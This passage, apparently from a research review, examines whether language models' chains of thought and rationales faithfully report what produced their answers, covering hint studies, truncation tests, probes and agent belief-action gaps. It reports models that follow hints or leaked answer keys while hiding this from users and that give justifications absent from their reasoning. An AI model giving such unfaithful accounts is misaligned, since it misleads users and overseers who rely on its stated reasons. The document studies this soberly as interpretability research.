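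Psychologists have the same problem with people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People sometimes didn't notice what had influenced them, or noticed it but didn't realise it had an effect. In the best-known case, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. They said they chose it for its quality and didn't mention its position. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked for their reasons rely on general theories about what would plausibly cause such a response. As evidence, they noted that observers who only guessed at the reasons gave similar explanations.

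*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that their review was selective, and that participants may have responded to what the experimenters seemed to expect. It also criticises the comparison with observers, because an observer's correct guess will match an accurate report as well as a made-up one. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment mistake what introspection is supposed to reveal. For instance, a shopper might correctly report that one pair felt softer without knowing that its position had made it feel that way.

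K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that verbal reports are data, but that researchers need to explain how people produce them. On their account, reports are most useful when people think aloud, saying what is currently in their short-term memory. People who are asked what caused their behavior may never have attended to the cause. Automatic processes leave little trace in short-term memory, so even a careful record of someone thinking aloud could miss a heuristic.

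A chain of thought resembles thinking aloud, while a rationale written after the answer resembles a report from memory. But a model may reason partly in the text itself and partly in hidden states that the text may not reflect.

### Faithful and plausible rationales

Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale reports what produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the rationale is to people. Readers can't judge faithfulness from the rationale alone, because they don't know how the model reached its answer. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge consults a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge will rely on it. Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend measuring faithfulness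 by degrees, because every explanation simplifies and will therefore fail on some input.

A rationale can also depend heavily on an answer without showing it. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied reasoning that was certain to be post-hoc, meaning that the model wrote it to fit an answer it already had. They gave a small Qwen3 model both the question and the answer and had it write the reasoning in between, much as Evans's participants justified solutions that they had been told were correct. One of their measures compares the model's uncertainty about each next token with and without the answer in its context:

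dependence = average of (uncertainty without the answer − uncertainty with the answer)

Uncertainty means entropy, which is zero when the model gives one next token all the probability and high when many tokens are about equally likely. When Peng and colleagues told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, its reasoning shared fewer words with the answer but depended on it more by this measure, so a reader looking for signs of rationalisation would have wrongly concluded that there was less of it.

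To compare the tests, suppose a model has to say which of two bags of rice is better value. Bag A holds 2 kilograms, costs $6 and has a "special offer" label. Bag B holds 5 kilograms, costs $10 and has no label. The model writes that better value means a lower price per kilogram, which is the price divided by the weight, and that bag A is therefore better value. The formula is correct, but it gives $3 per kilogram for A and $2 for B. Suppose also that the label alone led the model to favour A and the formula had no effect, though an experimenter wouldn't know this. Hypothesis (c) describes this situation, and a good test should reveal it.

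### Adding a cue and looking for it in the rationale

One approach is to add a cue to a question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the model's stated reasons mention the cue. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) did this by suggesting an answer, or by arranging the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always (A). In some cases, the cue changed the model's answer but its chain of thought gave other reasons. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) later tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The models often didn't mention the hints they had used. Young (2026) reports in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* that they mentioned some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time.

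Young's own study examines a reasoning model's thinking text separately from the answer that the user sees. It tested 12 open models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 of roughly 35,000 responses, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched both texts for words connected with the hint.

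| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking text mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Thinking text doesn't mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The thinking text mentioned the hint in almost 88% of these cases, but the answer did so in only about a third. This gap varied widely between models. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its thinking texts and in none of its 819 answers, while Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it in its thinking but left it out of its answer only 20% of the time. The kind of hint mattered too. When models followed a professor's opinion, 59% of the responses mentioned it in both texts.

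Some of these omissions may not be failures. Young counted a response as influenced if it gave the hinted wrong answer, whether or not the model would have given the same answer without the hint. On hard questions, the model must sometimes reach that answer on its own, and a rationale that leaves out the hint is then accurate. The keyword search is also more likely to find a match in a longer text. The thinking texts typically ran to more than 4,000 tokens, and the keywords included ordinary words such as "source", "sequence" and "evaluation". In most of the omissions that Young read closely, the answer was a single letter, with no reasons given at all.

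A mention of a hint is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because a model can repeat the hint while restating the question. In another study, Young found that classifying responses differently could change measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points.

Individual replies can be more informative than the totals. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash reasoned correctly that the right main bronchus is wider and more vertical than the left, which made option A correct. It then wrote that the answer key listed C and that it would go with C, but the user saw only the letter. If we take the thinking text at face value, this knowing-doing gap arose because the model chose to defer to the key, not because it followed a shortcut without noticing.

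DeepSeek-R1's reply to a question about diabetes and urinary catheters is harder to defend. Its thinking text gave a reason for the correct option, but its answer supported the hinted option with an explanation about diluted urine that appeared nowhere in the thinking text. That explanation could have influenced the choice only if the model had worked it out in its hidden states, which seems unlikely because the thinking text did discuss the hint.

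In the rice example, an experimenter could move the "special offer" label to bag B. The model would change its answer to B, still without mentioning the label, and the experimenter would rightly conclude that the rationale had left out an influence. But if the original rationale had ended with "and it is on special offer", a keyword search would have detected no omission, even though the claim that the formula had determined the answer would still be false.

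Tests that change a question can also count a correct explanation as unfaithful. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) discusses a related test in which a program inserts words into a question and checks whether the explanation mentions them. The inserted words may change the answer by drawing the model's attention to another part of the question, and the explanation may correctly cite that part without mentioning the inserted words.

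### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Another approach is to change the model's reasoning while keeping the question the same. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model reason about multiple-choice questions from eight tests. They cut each chain of thought off after every sentence and asked the model for an answer. If that answer matched the final one, the missing sentences probably hadn't affected the final answer. They also replaced one sentence with a version containing a mistake and let the model continue from there.

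One question described a population in which 30% of people owned a television and 24% of those people owned at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered 7.2%. When the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in the model's written reasoning, it calculated 6%. This wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67%, even though the correct answer, 7.2%, was slightly closer. The written calculation had clearly influenced the answer.

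The table gives results for four of the tests. The last two columns are approximate averages over all the points where the experimenters cut the reasoning or added a mistake.

| Test | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Answers changed by cutting | Answers changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
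| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model relied on its written reasoning for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions. It could answer 96% of the science questions without any reasoning, so there was little for the reasoning to change. Parcalabescu and Frank object that the method assumes a model needs the chain of thought to answer correctly. If it doesn't, an unchanged answer may only show that the model could also answer from the question alone.

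On LogiQA, chain-of-thought reasoning changed many of the model's answers, but the model was right about as often as before. Reasoning can therefore influence an answer without being a successful analytic process.

An unchanged answer has other possible explanations. Lanham and colleagues estimate that at least 80% of the inserted mistakes were plausible, so up to a fifth may not have been. The model could also have corrected a mistake in the sentences it wrote afterwards, in which case it kept its answer because it was using the reasoning.

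Larger models tended to rely less on written reasoning. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model was more likely than the 175-billion-parameter model to change its answer after reasoning. Reliance also fell when Lanham and colleagues used easier addition problems. The larger model's lower reliance doesn't necessarily mean that its stated reasons were less accurate, because it may have been able to solve more problems without writing out its reasoning.

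Two other experiments tested why written reasoning helps. Replacing the chain of thought with rows of dots gave the model more tokens to process but didn't improve its accuracy, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the benefit for this model. A model trained to use the dots might do better. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests that the original wording didn't carry useful information beyond its meaning.

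*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tests which parts of a chain of thought influence the model's answer. For each problem, the researchers created up to five versions of the reasoning, each with a corrupted step at a different position, and removed everything after that step so that the model couldn't repair it. According to Young's summary, the influence of the reasoning declined after about 70% to 85% of its length. This could mean that the last steps only look like reasoning, or that the text already contained the answer by then and the later steps repeated it.

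The researchers used only problems that the model had answered correctly. This sensibly separates poor reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, but it leaves out wrong answers, which matter most for studying knowing-doing gaps. A model could follow its written steps whenever they lead to the right answer but abandon them when a strong cue favours a different one.

If an experimenter cut off the rice rationale just before the formula, the answer would still be A, and the experimenter would rightly conclude that the formula hadn't mattered. Changing the last sentence to "Bag B is therefore better value" would probably change the final answer to B, because a model is likely to repeat a conclusion it has just written. Both results would be correct, because the final answer depended on the written conclusion, which in turn depended on the label.

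### Predicting answers to altered questions

A faithful rationale should also help someone predict what the model will do when the question changes. If the model chose rice by price per kilogram, it should switch to bag B when the price of bag A rises enough. In the invented example, it would still choose A at $60, which contradicts the rationale. Lowering the price of bag A to $2 would be a poor test, because the model would then choose A whether it used the formula or the label.

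Jacovi and Goldberg describe a version of this test called forward simulation, in which people see a question and an explanation and try to predict the model's answer. People's own knowledge can distort the results. If a model is usually right and its explanation contains a good argument, a reader can predict its answer by working out the correct one independently. To show that the explanation helped, an experimenter would need to compare these predictions with those of people who hadn't seen the explanation, preferably on questions the model gets wrong.

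Even that comparison could mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who saw the highlights would learn when to trust the program, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how it reached its answers.

An automated version turns the explanation into a new question. If the stated reasons were sufficient for the original answer, the model should give the same answer when it receives them as input. Parcalabescu and Frank report that Atanasova and colleagues (2023) classified up to 14% of explanations as unfaithful this way on a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and up to 40% on a set about common sense. But Atanasova and colleagues had to write different rules for building the new questions in each set, which may explain some of the difference.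 A test that inserted words into the original questions did not show such a large difference between the two sets.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a test that is easier to automate. The researchers edit a model's explanation as little as possible so that it supports a different answer, then give it to the model in a new session along with the original question. If the model switches to the new answer, they count the original explanation as faithful. However, a model that follows whatever reasoning it is given would also pass. Avena and colleagues found that plausible but mistaken reasoning in the prompt can lead models to wrong answers. In the rice example, an edited rationale in favour of bag B might well change the model's answer, and the test would then count as faithful a rationale that had nothing to do with the original choice.

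The same paper's second measure averages three scores and counts the top quarter of explanations on each set of questions as faithful. It can rank explanations, but it can't show how many are faithful, because the share is about 25% by design.

Conflict items with matched controls would be better suited to testing predictions. In Li and colleagues' couch and lamp questions, a model that hires a van for the couch and cites its weight should choose to carry the lamp. If it hires a van for the lamp too, either weight didn't determine the first choice or the model treats the lamp as heavy. The reason it gives for the second choice might show which explanation is correct.

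### Training in the reasons and asking for them

In the tests described so far, nobody knows what really produced the model's answer. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, reduced this problem by training models to make choices for known reasons. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with a different kind of choice to make. "Macbeth", for example, was always choosing between two condos. The options in each kind of choice differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. The decision-maker chose the option with the higher score:

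score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here each x is the value of an attribute, adjusted to a common scale, and each w is that attribute's weight. A negative weight on ceiling height meant Macbeth preferred low ceilings.

Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices, 50 by each decision-maker. The training examples never included the weights. The models then made new choices, which the researchers used to estimate the weights each model was using. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had mostly worked.

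In separate conversations, the models then had to imagine making a choice and report how heavily they were weighing each attribute. Their earlier choices weren't in the context, so they couldn't work out the weights from those. The reported weights correlated with the weights in use at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

This experiment includes a good control for the kind of guessing that Nisbett and Wilson described. Plunkett and colleagues also asked the original models, which hadn't learned the new preferences, to report their weights. If common sense had been enough to produce the reports, these models should have done about as well, but their reports correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights that the trained models were using.

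Training also improved the reports. The researchers gave the models examples of correct reports for half of the decision-makers, and the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The improvement carried over to 100 new kinds of choice for which the models had received no preferences and had to rely on their own ideas of what someone would want. The correlations for these choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. For comparison, the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of in people is about 0.80.

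A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports accounted for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. Some of the discrepancy may come from errors in the weights themselves, since the researchers estimated each set of five from just 50 new choices. The results for the new kinds of choice are also harder to interpret than the others. A model's own preferences probably follow common sense, so it could report them fairly accurately by guessing what most people want.

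Plunkett and colleagues suggest that training a model to prefer low ceilings may also train it to say that it prefers them. They don't claim that the models found their weights by introspection. If training did have this effect, the model's report would be accurate, but the process that made the choice wouldn't have produced it. Because the choice and the report come from the same training, their agreement doesn't show that one is based on the other.

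The method also can't distinguish a single process that adds up cues from two competing processes. The weights summarise many choices, and the statistical model used to estimate them assumes that the attributes add up. If a language model used a strict rule for some choices and a shortcut for others, the calculation would still produce five weights. A language model that reported those weights correctly would be describing its behaviour and not the process behind it.

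For the rice, an experimenter could estimate how much price, weight and labels affected the model's choices across many pairs of bags, then ask the model how much each one mattered. If the label mattered most, a model that named it would be right and one that named price per kilogram would be wrong. Even if the model answered correctly, its original rationale would still be misleading. Plunkett and colleagues similarly distinguish what models can report when asked from what they report unprompted.

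### Self-consistency and incomplete reports

Most of these tests compare a model's outputs with each other. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that they therefore measure self-consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't establish it. A model's answer and explanation could agree even if entirely separate parts of the network produced them. A model could also contradict itself while using the same parts for both.

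According to Jacovi and Goldberg, many tests assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Evans's three accounts of conflict in human reasoning are a counterexample, because they describe different processes that can produce the same pattern of answers. Anthropic's researchers found that a Claude model explained an addition by the method taught in schools, although it had computed the answer another way. Its explanation would still correctly predict its answers to other sums.

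Parcalabescu and Frank compared several of the tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, and the results differed widely. If the tests all measured faithfulness, they should agree more than this. Parcalabescu and Frank also proposed their own measure, which estimates how much each token of the question contributes to the answer and to the explanation by hiding different combinations of tokens and recording how the model's probabilities change. In the rice example, "special offer" should contribute heavily to the answer, while the prices and weights might contribute more to the explanation, and this mismatch would lower the score. The researchers say that their measure, like the other tests, only measures self-consistency, although it comes closer to how the model processes its input.

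A failed test is not always evidence of a false report. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that a model shouldn't be expected to mention a cue that it didn't recognise. In Young's study, for example, neither text mentioned the hint in 38% of the cases where the hint was a visual pattern, compared with 2% when it was a professor's opinion. A model may be able to respond to a pattern that it can't describe. Its rationale would still be incomplete and would still mislead anyone who relied on it, but the cause would be a limit on what the model could report.

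A chain of thought can be necessary for an answer and still leave out part of what produced it. Under hypothesis (b), the model in the rice example really did compare the prices per kilogram, but the label outweighed a one-dollar difference. The model would then abandon bag A at $60, as the rationale predicts, and removing the comparison from its reasoning might well affect its choices. An experimenter who changed only the prices or the reasoning could therefore conclude that the rationale was faithful. Moving the label would reveal the cue that the rationale left out. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning can influence an answer without being a faithful account of it.

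This matters for knowing-doing gaps because a rationale that states the correct rule and omits the cue fits both (b), where the rule was one of the real reasons, and (c), where it wasn't. A test that only checks whether the rationale mentions the cue can't distinguish the two. An experimenter also has to change something the rule depends on, such as the price, and see whether the choice ever changes in response.

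### Conflicts that models notice and leave out

Some models write about a conflict while they reason but don't tell the user about it. *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) gave five recent models multiple-choice questions together with a document that argued for a wrong answer. It used only questions that all the models could reliably answer without the document. The models chose the document's answer more often than the correct one on every set of questions except one, whose documents made openly absurd claims.

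Only about a third of the answers mentioned that the document contradicted the model's prior knowledge. For Gemini and two open models, from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, the reasoning mentioned the conflict more often than the short justification given to the user. For Claude, the justification mentioned it much more often. So a model's recorded reasoning isn't always more complete than its justification.

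Models that mentioned the conflict to the user were much more likely to keep the correct answer. Mentioning it may have helped them do so, or they may have mentioned it because they were already going to reject the document's answer. Gemini and Qwen sometimes pointed out the conflict and chose the document's answer anyway, which is a clearer case of a knowing-doing gap. Following a document isn't always a mistake, though, since a user who supplies one may want an answer based on it.

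In a second experiment, the models had to use such documents in realistic tasks, like writing a leaflet. They noted the conflict in nearly all cases when the document was implausible, but in only about 25% when it was highly plausible. So in some of the cases where the models didn't mention a conflict, they may have found the document convincing and had no conflict to report.

In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models a prompt that assigned two opposing roles with equal authority, such as favouring the buyer and favouring the seller. The models acknowledged a conflict 72% of the time when asked directly whether the two roles were compatible. When they carried out a task in both roles, they stated that the roles were incompatible in only 22% of their responses. Another 36% mentioned some tension, and 42% mentioned no tension.

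The models usually settled the conflict anyway. They followed one role and dropped the other in 45% of responses, and 30% looked like compromises. But a language model that graded the responses placed 35% of these compromises closer to one role than the other. In the buyer and seller prompts, 62% of the compromises favoured the buyer.

The gap between 72% and 22% doesn't show that the models detected a conflict during the task. Asking directly whether two roles are compatible hints that they may not be, and some models might answer that almost any two roles conflict. Asking the same question about compatible roles would show how often this happens. Llama 3.1 8B acknowledged the conflict in nearly all the direct checks but rarely during a task. It may have detected the conflict during the tasks without mentioning it, or only when asked directly, and its written responses don't show which.

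## Reading hidden states for knowledge the answer does not use

A model's hidden states may carry information that never appears in its text. Researchers look for it with linear probes, which they train on hidden states while leaving the model itself unchanged. For the car wash, an experimenter could give a model several hundred questions, some where the car has to be at the destination and some where it doesn't, and save the hidden state h at the last token of each. The probe then computes

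probability that the car is needed = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w · h + b

Training adjusts the vector w and the number b until the probability is close to 1 for the questions that need the car and close to 0 for the others. A penalty on large weights makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training examples. The experimenter tests the probe on new questions and usually trains a separate probe for each layer.

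Many studies report a probe's success as an AUROC. This is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random example with the property than to a random example without it, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

High accuracy on new questions shows that a simple formula can read the information from the hidden state, but not that the model uses that information. For example, the hidden state for the word "car" contains the information that the word is "car", whether or not later layers use it.

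### What a probe can learn on its own

A probe has weights of its own, so it may learn a task instead of finding the answer in the model. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task. Suppose a probe can tell nouns from verbs. For the control task, the experimenter gives every word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict those labels. The model can't have represented labels the experimenter has just made up, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which word goes with which label. High accuracy on nouns and verbs is impressive only to the extent that it exceeds accuracy on the control task.

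Differences in wording can also inflate a probe's accuracy. If every question that needs the car contains the word "wash", the probe only has to detect that word. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tried to avoid this problem when they probed hidden states for cognitive biases. They gave both prompts in each pair a line of guidance about the same heuristic, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the presence of an instruction about bias. For the tendency to choose the first option, one prompt said that items listed first "may deserve closer consideration", and the other warned that presentation order doesn't reliably indicate quality. The probes told the two versions apart 97.8% of the time on average across four families of bias.

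This design is better, but one version still recommends the heuristic and the other warns against it, so a probe can succeed by detecting which advice the model received. The labels don't record whether the model's answer was biased.

### The right word behind a wrong answer

The important trials for the knowing-doing gap are those the model answers wrongly. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, tested a probe on such trials. Their prompts assigned words to keys, such as KEY1 = [apple] and later KEY2 = [banana], with hundreds of tokens of filler after each, and then asked for the value of KEY1. In a harder version, the prompt gave a single key several values in turn and asked for the first. The filler repeated the competing word 12 times, so recency and repetition both favoured the wrong answer, making each prompt a simple conflict item. With about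 50 possible answers, guessing would succeed about 2% of the time.

The researchers trained the probe on half of the trials to predict the correct word from the hidden state at the point where the model answers. They tested it on the trials in the other half in which the model chose a wrong word from the list. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B.

| Question and length of filler | Model correct (all trials) | Probe correct on wrong answers, middle layer | Probe correct on wrong answers, last layer |
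|---|---|---|---|
| Value of KEY1, 256 tokens | 20% | 8% | 74% |
| Value of KEY1, 512 tokens | 0% | 3% | 39% |
| First value, 256 tokens | 7% | 4% | 35% |
| First value, 512 tokens | 0% | 2% | 12% |

In the easiest condition, the probe recovered the correct word on 73.9% of the trials that the model got wrong. Information about the correct word had evidently reached the last hidden state without determining the answer. Recovery rates in the other conditions were much lower, though still above chance.

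The model's choice is also a linear readout of this hidden state, because each word's score is its stored vector multiplied by the final hidden state. So the probe succeeded by weighting the same numbers differently. Training the probe on the correct answers could have made it discount a word that the filler had repeated, whereas the model uses its stored vectors for every kind of text. A single process that adds up cues, as in hypothesis (b), would produce the same result, because the total would include some support for the correct word and more for the repeated one.

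Karim and colleagues express the gap as the ratio of the information about the correct word in the model's answers to that in its hidden states. In the easiest condition, they estimate at least 0.45 units for the answers and about 2.3 for the hidden states, as read by a probe, out of a possible 3.9. The first figure is a minimum, so it doesn't show that the answers contained little information. They describe the second as a rough guide because it comes only from trials with wrong answers.

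The researchers then restated the correct value every 128 tokens in the filler. With 1,024 tokens of filler, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on the KEY1 question from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. They conclude that distance had caused the failure. But the restatement also put the correct value close to the question, so recency no longer favoured the wrong one. They designed a comparison that restated the wrong value instead but report no results from it.

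The researchers used patching to test where the correct word enters, copying the output of single steps from runs with random filler into runs with the repeated competitor. Copying one late attention step recovered up to 36% of the lost preference for the correct word. At least some of the relevant information therefore seems to arrive late, which fits the probe's low accuracy in the middle layer.

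### A correct answer that leads early and loses later

*Right Frame, Wrong Rule* (Elbadry, Heakl et al., 2026) reports the opposite order, with the correct answer ahead in early layers and behind in later ones. Each finance question had four options: a correct and an incorrect answer under Islamic rules, and one of each under Western rules. For a late loan payment, the correct Islamic answer is a non-compounding penalty that goes to charity, and the correct Western answer is a late fee plus interest. When the user asked for a "Shariah-compliant option", two large open models chose an Islamic answer about 97% of the time, but 57% of one model's Islamic answers and 66% of the other's were incorrect. For three frontier models, the error rates were 6% to 11%.

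To follow the models' preferences through the layers, the researchers used a logit lens, which requires no training. It multiplies the hidden state at an intermediate layer by the model's stored vectors, as if that layer were the last, and so shows which answer would win at that point. They then calculated a margin for each layer L:

m(L) = p(correct Islamic answer) − p(incorrect Islamic answer)

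Elbadry and colleagues examined eight open models. In six of them, the margin was positive in early layers and turned negative later. The largest reversal was in ALLaM-7B, a model built for Arabic, whose margin fell from +0.59 to −0.31. In the two Gemma-3 models, the margin was never positive. The researchers conclude that the six models had the correct answer and suppressed it, while the Gemma-3 models lacked the knowledge.

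If this is right, the six models come close to what hypothesis (a) predicts, but the early lead is hard to interpret. The researchers classified the models by the sign of the margin at its peak, and a margin that fluctuated around zero would be positive in some layer by chance. Such fluctuation can't explain a value as large as +0.59, but a logit lens is less reliable in early layers, where hidden states may not yet be in a form that can be decoded with the stored vectors. A preference for an option's position could also create an early lead, and the researchers didn't test every order of the options. They treat the readings as descriptive and base their causal claims on patching alone.

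Missing knowledge may explain more of the errors than the readings suggest. A model that chose randomly between the two Islamic options would be wrong half the time, so an error rate of 57% is no better than guessing. On a separate set of questions about Islamic concepts with no Western counterpart, 52% to 58% of the Islamic answers from models outside the frontier group were wrong.

The patching experiment covered five kinds of cue, including a request for a Shariah-compliant option and the user's name or location. The researchers took questions where a cue had moved a model from the correct Western answer to the incorrect Islamic one, and copied hidden states from the run without the cue into the run with it. From a point between 55% and 84% of the way through the layers, depending on the model and the cue, this restored the Western answer in 59% to 100% of cases. The experiment couldn't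 show whether the correct Islamic answer was still available, because the copied states came from runs in which the model had chosen the Western one.

### Beliefs, preferences and moves in a grid

An agent may act badly because it is wrong about its situation, because it prefers the wrong outcome, or because it fails to act on what it believes and prefers. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step, they showed the model the whole grid and told it whether it held the key. It then wrote out its reasoning and moved left, right, up or down. It made 3,194 decisions over 200 runs. For comparison, the researchers also made it choose a move before writing any reasoning.

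They estimated the model's beliefs before reasoning by probing the hidden states of the last three tokens of the prompt, and its beliefs after reasoning by probing those of the last three tokens of the reasoning. Linear probes predicted whether the model had the key and whether the door was open, and a small neural network predicted the model's position. The table shows the probes' accuracy in situations that were not in their training data.

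| What the probe predicted | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model had the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Whether the door was open | 100% | 88.6% |
| Exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Position to within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |

Random guessing would find the exact position 2.6% of the time. All of these facts became harder to read from the hidden states after reasoning. The model may still have kept track of them, since the last tokens of the reasoning may have mostly carried information about the coming move.

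The researchers inferred the model's preferences from its moves. They gave each situation a value g, which they calculated from the hidden states the model had in that situation, and chose the calculation so that the model's actual moves would be as likely as possible under this formula:

probability of a move = e^g(where it leads) / sum of e^g(where each of the four moves leads)

They fitted the values separately for moves made before and after reasoning. The regret of a move is the value of the best situation the model could have moved to, minus the value of the one it did move to. Since the probes gave probabilities for many possible situations, the researchers averaged the regret over them and divided it into two parts:

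expected regret = belief-action gap + value of knowing the situation

Regret is the sum of the belief-action gap and the value of knowing the situation. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best single move, given the decoded beliefs, minus the expected value of the move the model made. The value of knowing the situation is how much higher the expected value would be if the model could choose its move with full knowledge of its exact situation, compared with that best single move. In the paper's invented example, the model moves right, for an expected value of 2.47. Moving up would have been worth 3.95, and choosing with full knowledge would have been worth 5.34. The belief-action gap is therefore 1.48, the value of knowing the situation is 1.39, and the regret is 2.87.

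| | All decisions, before reasoning | All decisions, after | New situations, before reasoning | New situations, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of knowing the situation | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

Across all decisions, the belief-action gap made up 69% of the regret before reasoning and 46% after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the model's moves more consistent with its beliefs, even though the decoded beliefs became less precise.

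These shares depend heavily on the probes. In situations that were new to the probes, the belief-action gap made up only 45% of the regret before reasoning and 30% after it. The model could see the whole grid in every case, so there is little reason to think it was less certain in those situations. But the probes read its hidden states less precisely there, and the calculation counts the probes' uncertainty as the model's.

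The inferred preferences are a bigger problem because the fitted values predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves in new situations before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. Much of the belief-action gap before reasoning could therefore come from fitted values that described the model's preferences poorly. The formula also treats choices as partly random, so a model that followed it perfectly would still have some regret. Regret is measured against the inferred preferences, so a move away from the goal can have none. The results don't show that 69% of the model's bad moves came from failing to use its knowledge.

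In a separate experiment with a four-room grid, the researchers fitted the values to the moves of a program that always takes the shortest route. Accuracy on new situations rose from 45.4% for the model's own moves to 96.0% for the program's. They take this to mean that the hidden states rank the moves better than the model's behaviour does. But the training data supplied the best routes. Even if the hidden states encode only the model's position and the model never worked out a route, fitting to the program's moves could reveal which positions are closer to the goal. A control task like Hewitt and Liang's would use shortest routes to an arbitrary cell. If accuracy stayed near 96%, the original result would be little evidence that the model knows the route.

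The clearest examples of unused knowledge are three decisions in which the model tried to move into a blocked cell. When the researchers asked it separately whether that direction was blocked, it correctly said yes. But they chose these cases because the model had failed, and the question itself may have led the model to check something it had overlooked.

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at regular intervals and made the model choose a move immediately. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the text, often long before the text announced a decision. In a smaller set of decisions, they asked six questions after each sentence, about four neighbouring cells, the key and the door. The preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with any answer switching between right and wrong. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move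 to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct.

Errors in how the model represents these six facts therefore explain few of the changes. This doesn't show that the model computed the right move and then output a different one. A model can represent every neighbouring wall correctly and still make a planning error, such as miscounting the route to the door, so that it has no correct plan to ignore.

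Changing the written reasoning affected the model's moves much more than the researchers' edits to its hidden states did. When the researchers added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, the model usually switched to it. It did so in 62.5% of the cases where it had been at least 95% sure of the move it would otherwise have made. Adding a direction associated with a particular move to the hidden states produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than adding a random direction did. Replacing the hidden states of the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases. The researchers note that different edits might work better.

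### Signs that something is wrong

A hidden state may also indicate an error without containing the correct answer. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave four small Llama and Qwen models arithmetic problems with two to four steps. In some conversations they replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one, such as a number one too high or ten times too large. Probes distinguished these conversations from the originals with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model, but the models' text almost never expressed doubt.

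Some of this success probably came from the text alone. A probe trained on the average of the token vectors that enter the first layer, before the model has processed anything, already reached an AUROC of about 0.91. Correct answers to template problems may also tend to be rounder numbers than incorrect ones. However, the probes also detected types of error that were missing from their training, with an AUROC above 0.91 for every type and model. This suggests a more general signal, although the same result could occur if wrong numbers tend to look odd.

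The probe's score didn't predict whether an injected error would lead to a wrong final answer (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). However, without extended reasoning the models solved only 23% to 31% of the original problems, and the injected errors lowered this by just 4 to 8 percentage points. Few of the errors therefore turned a right answer into a wrong one.

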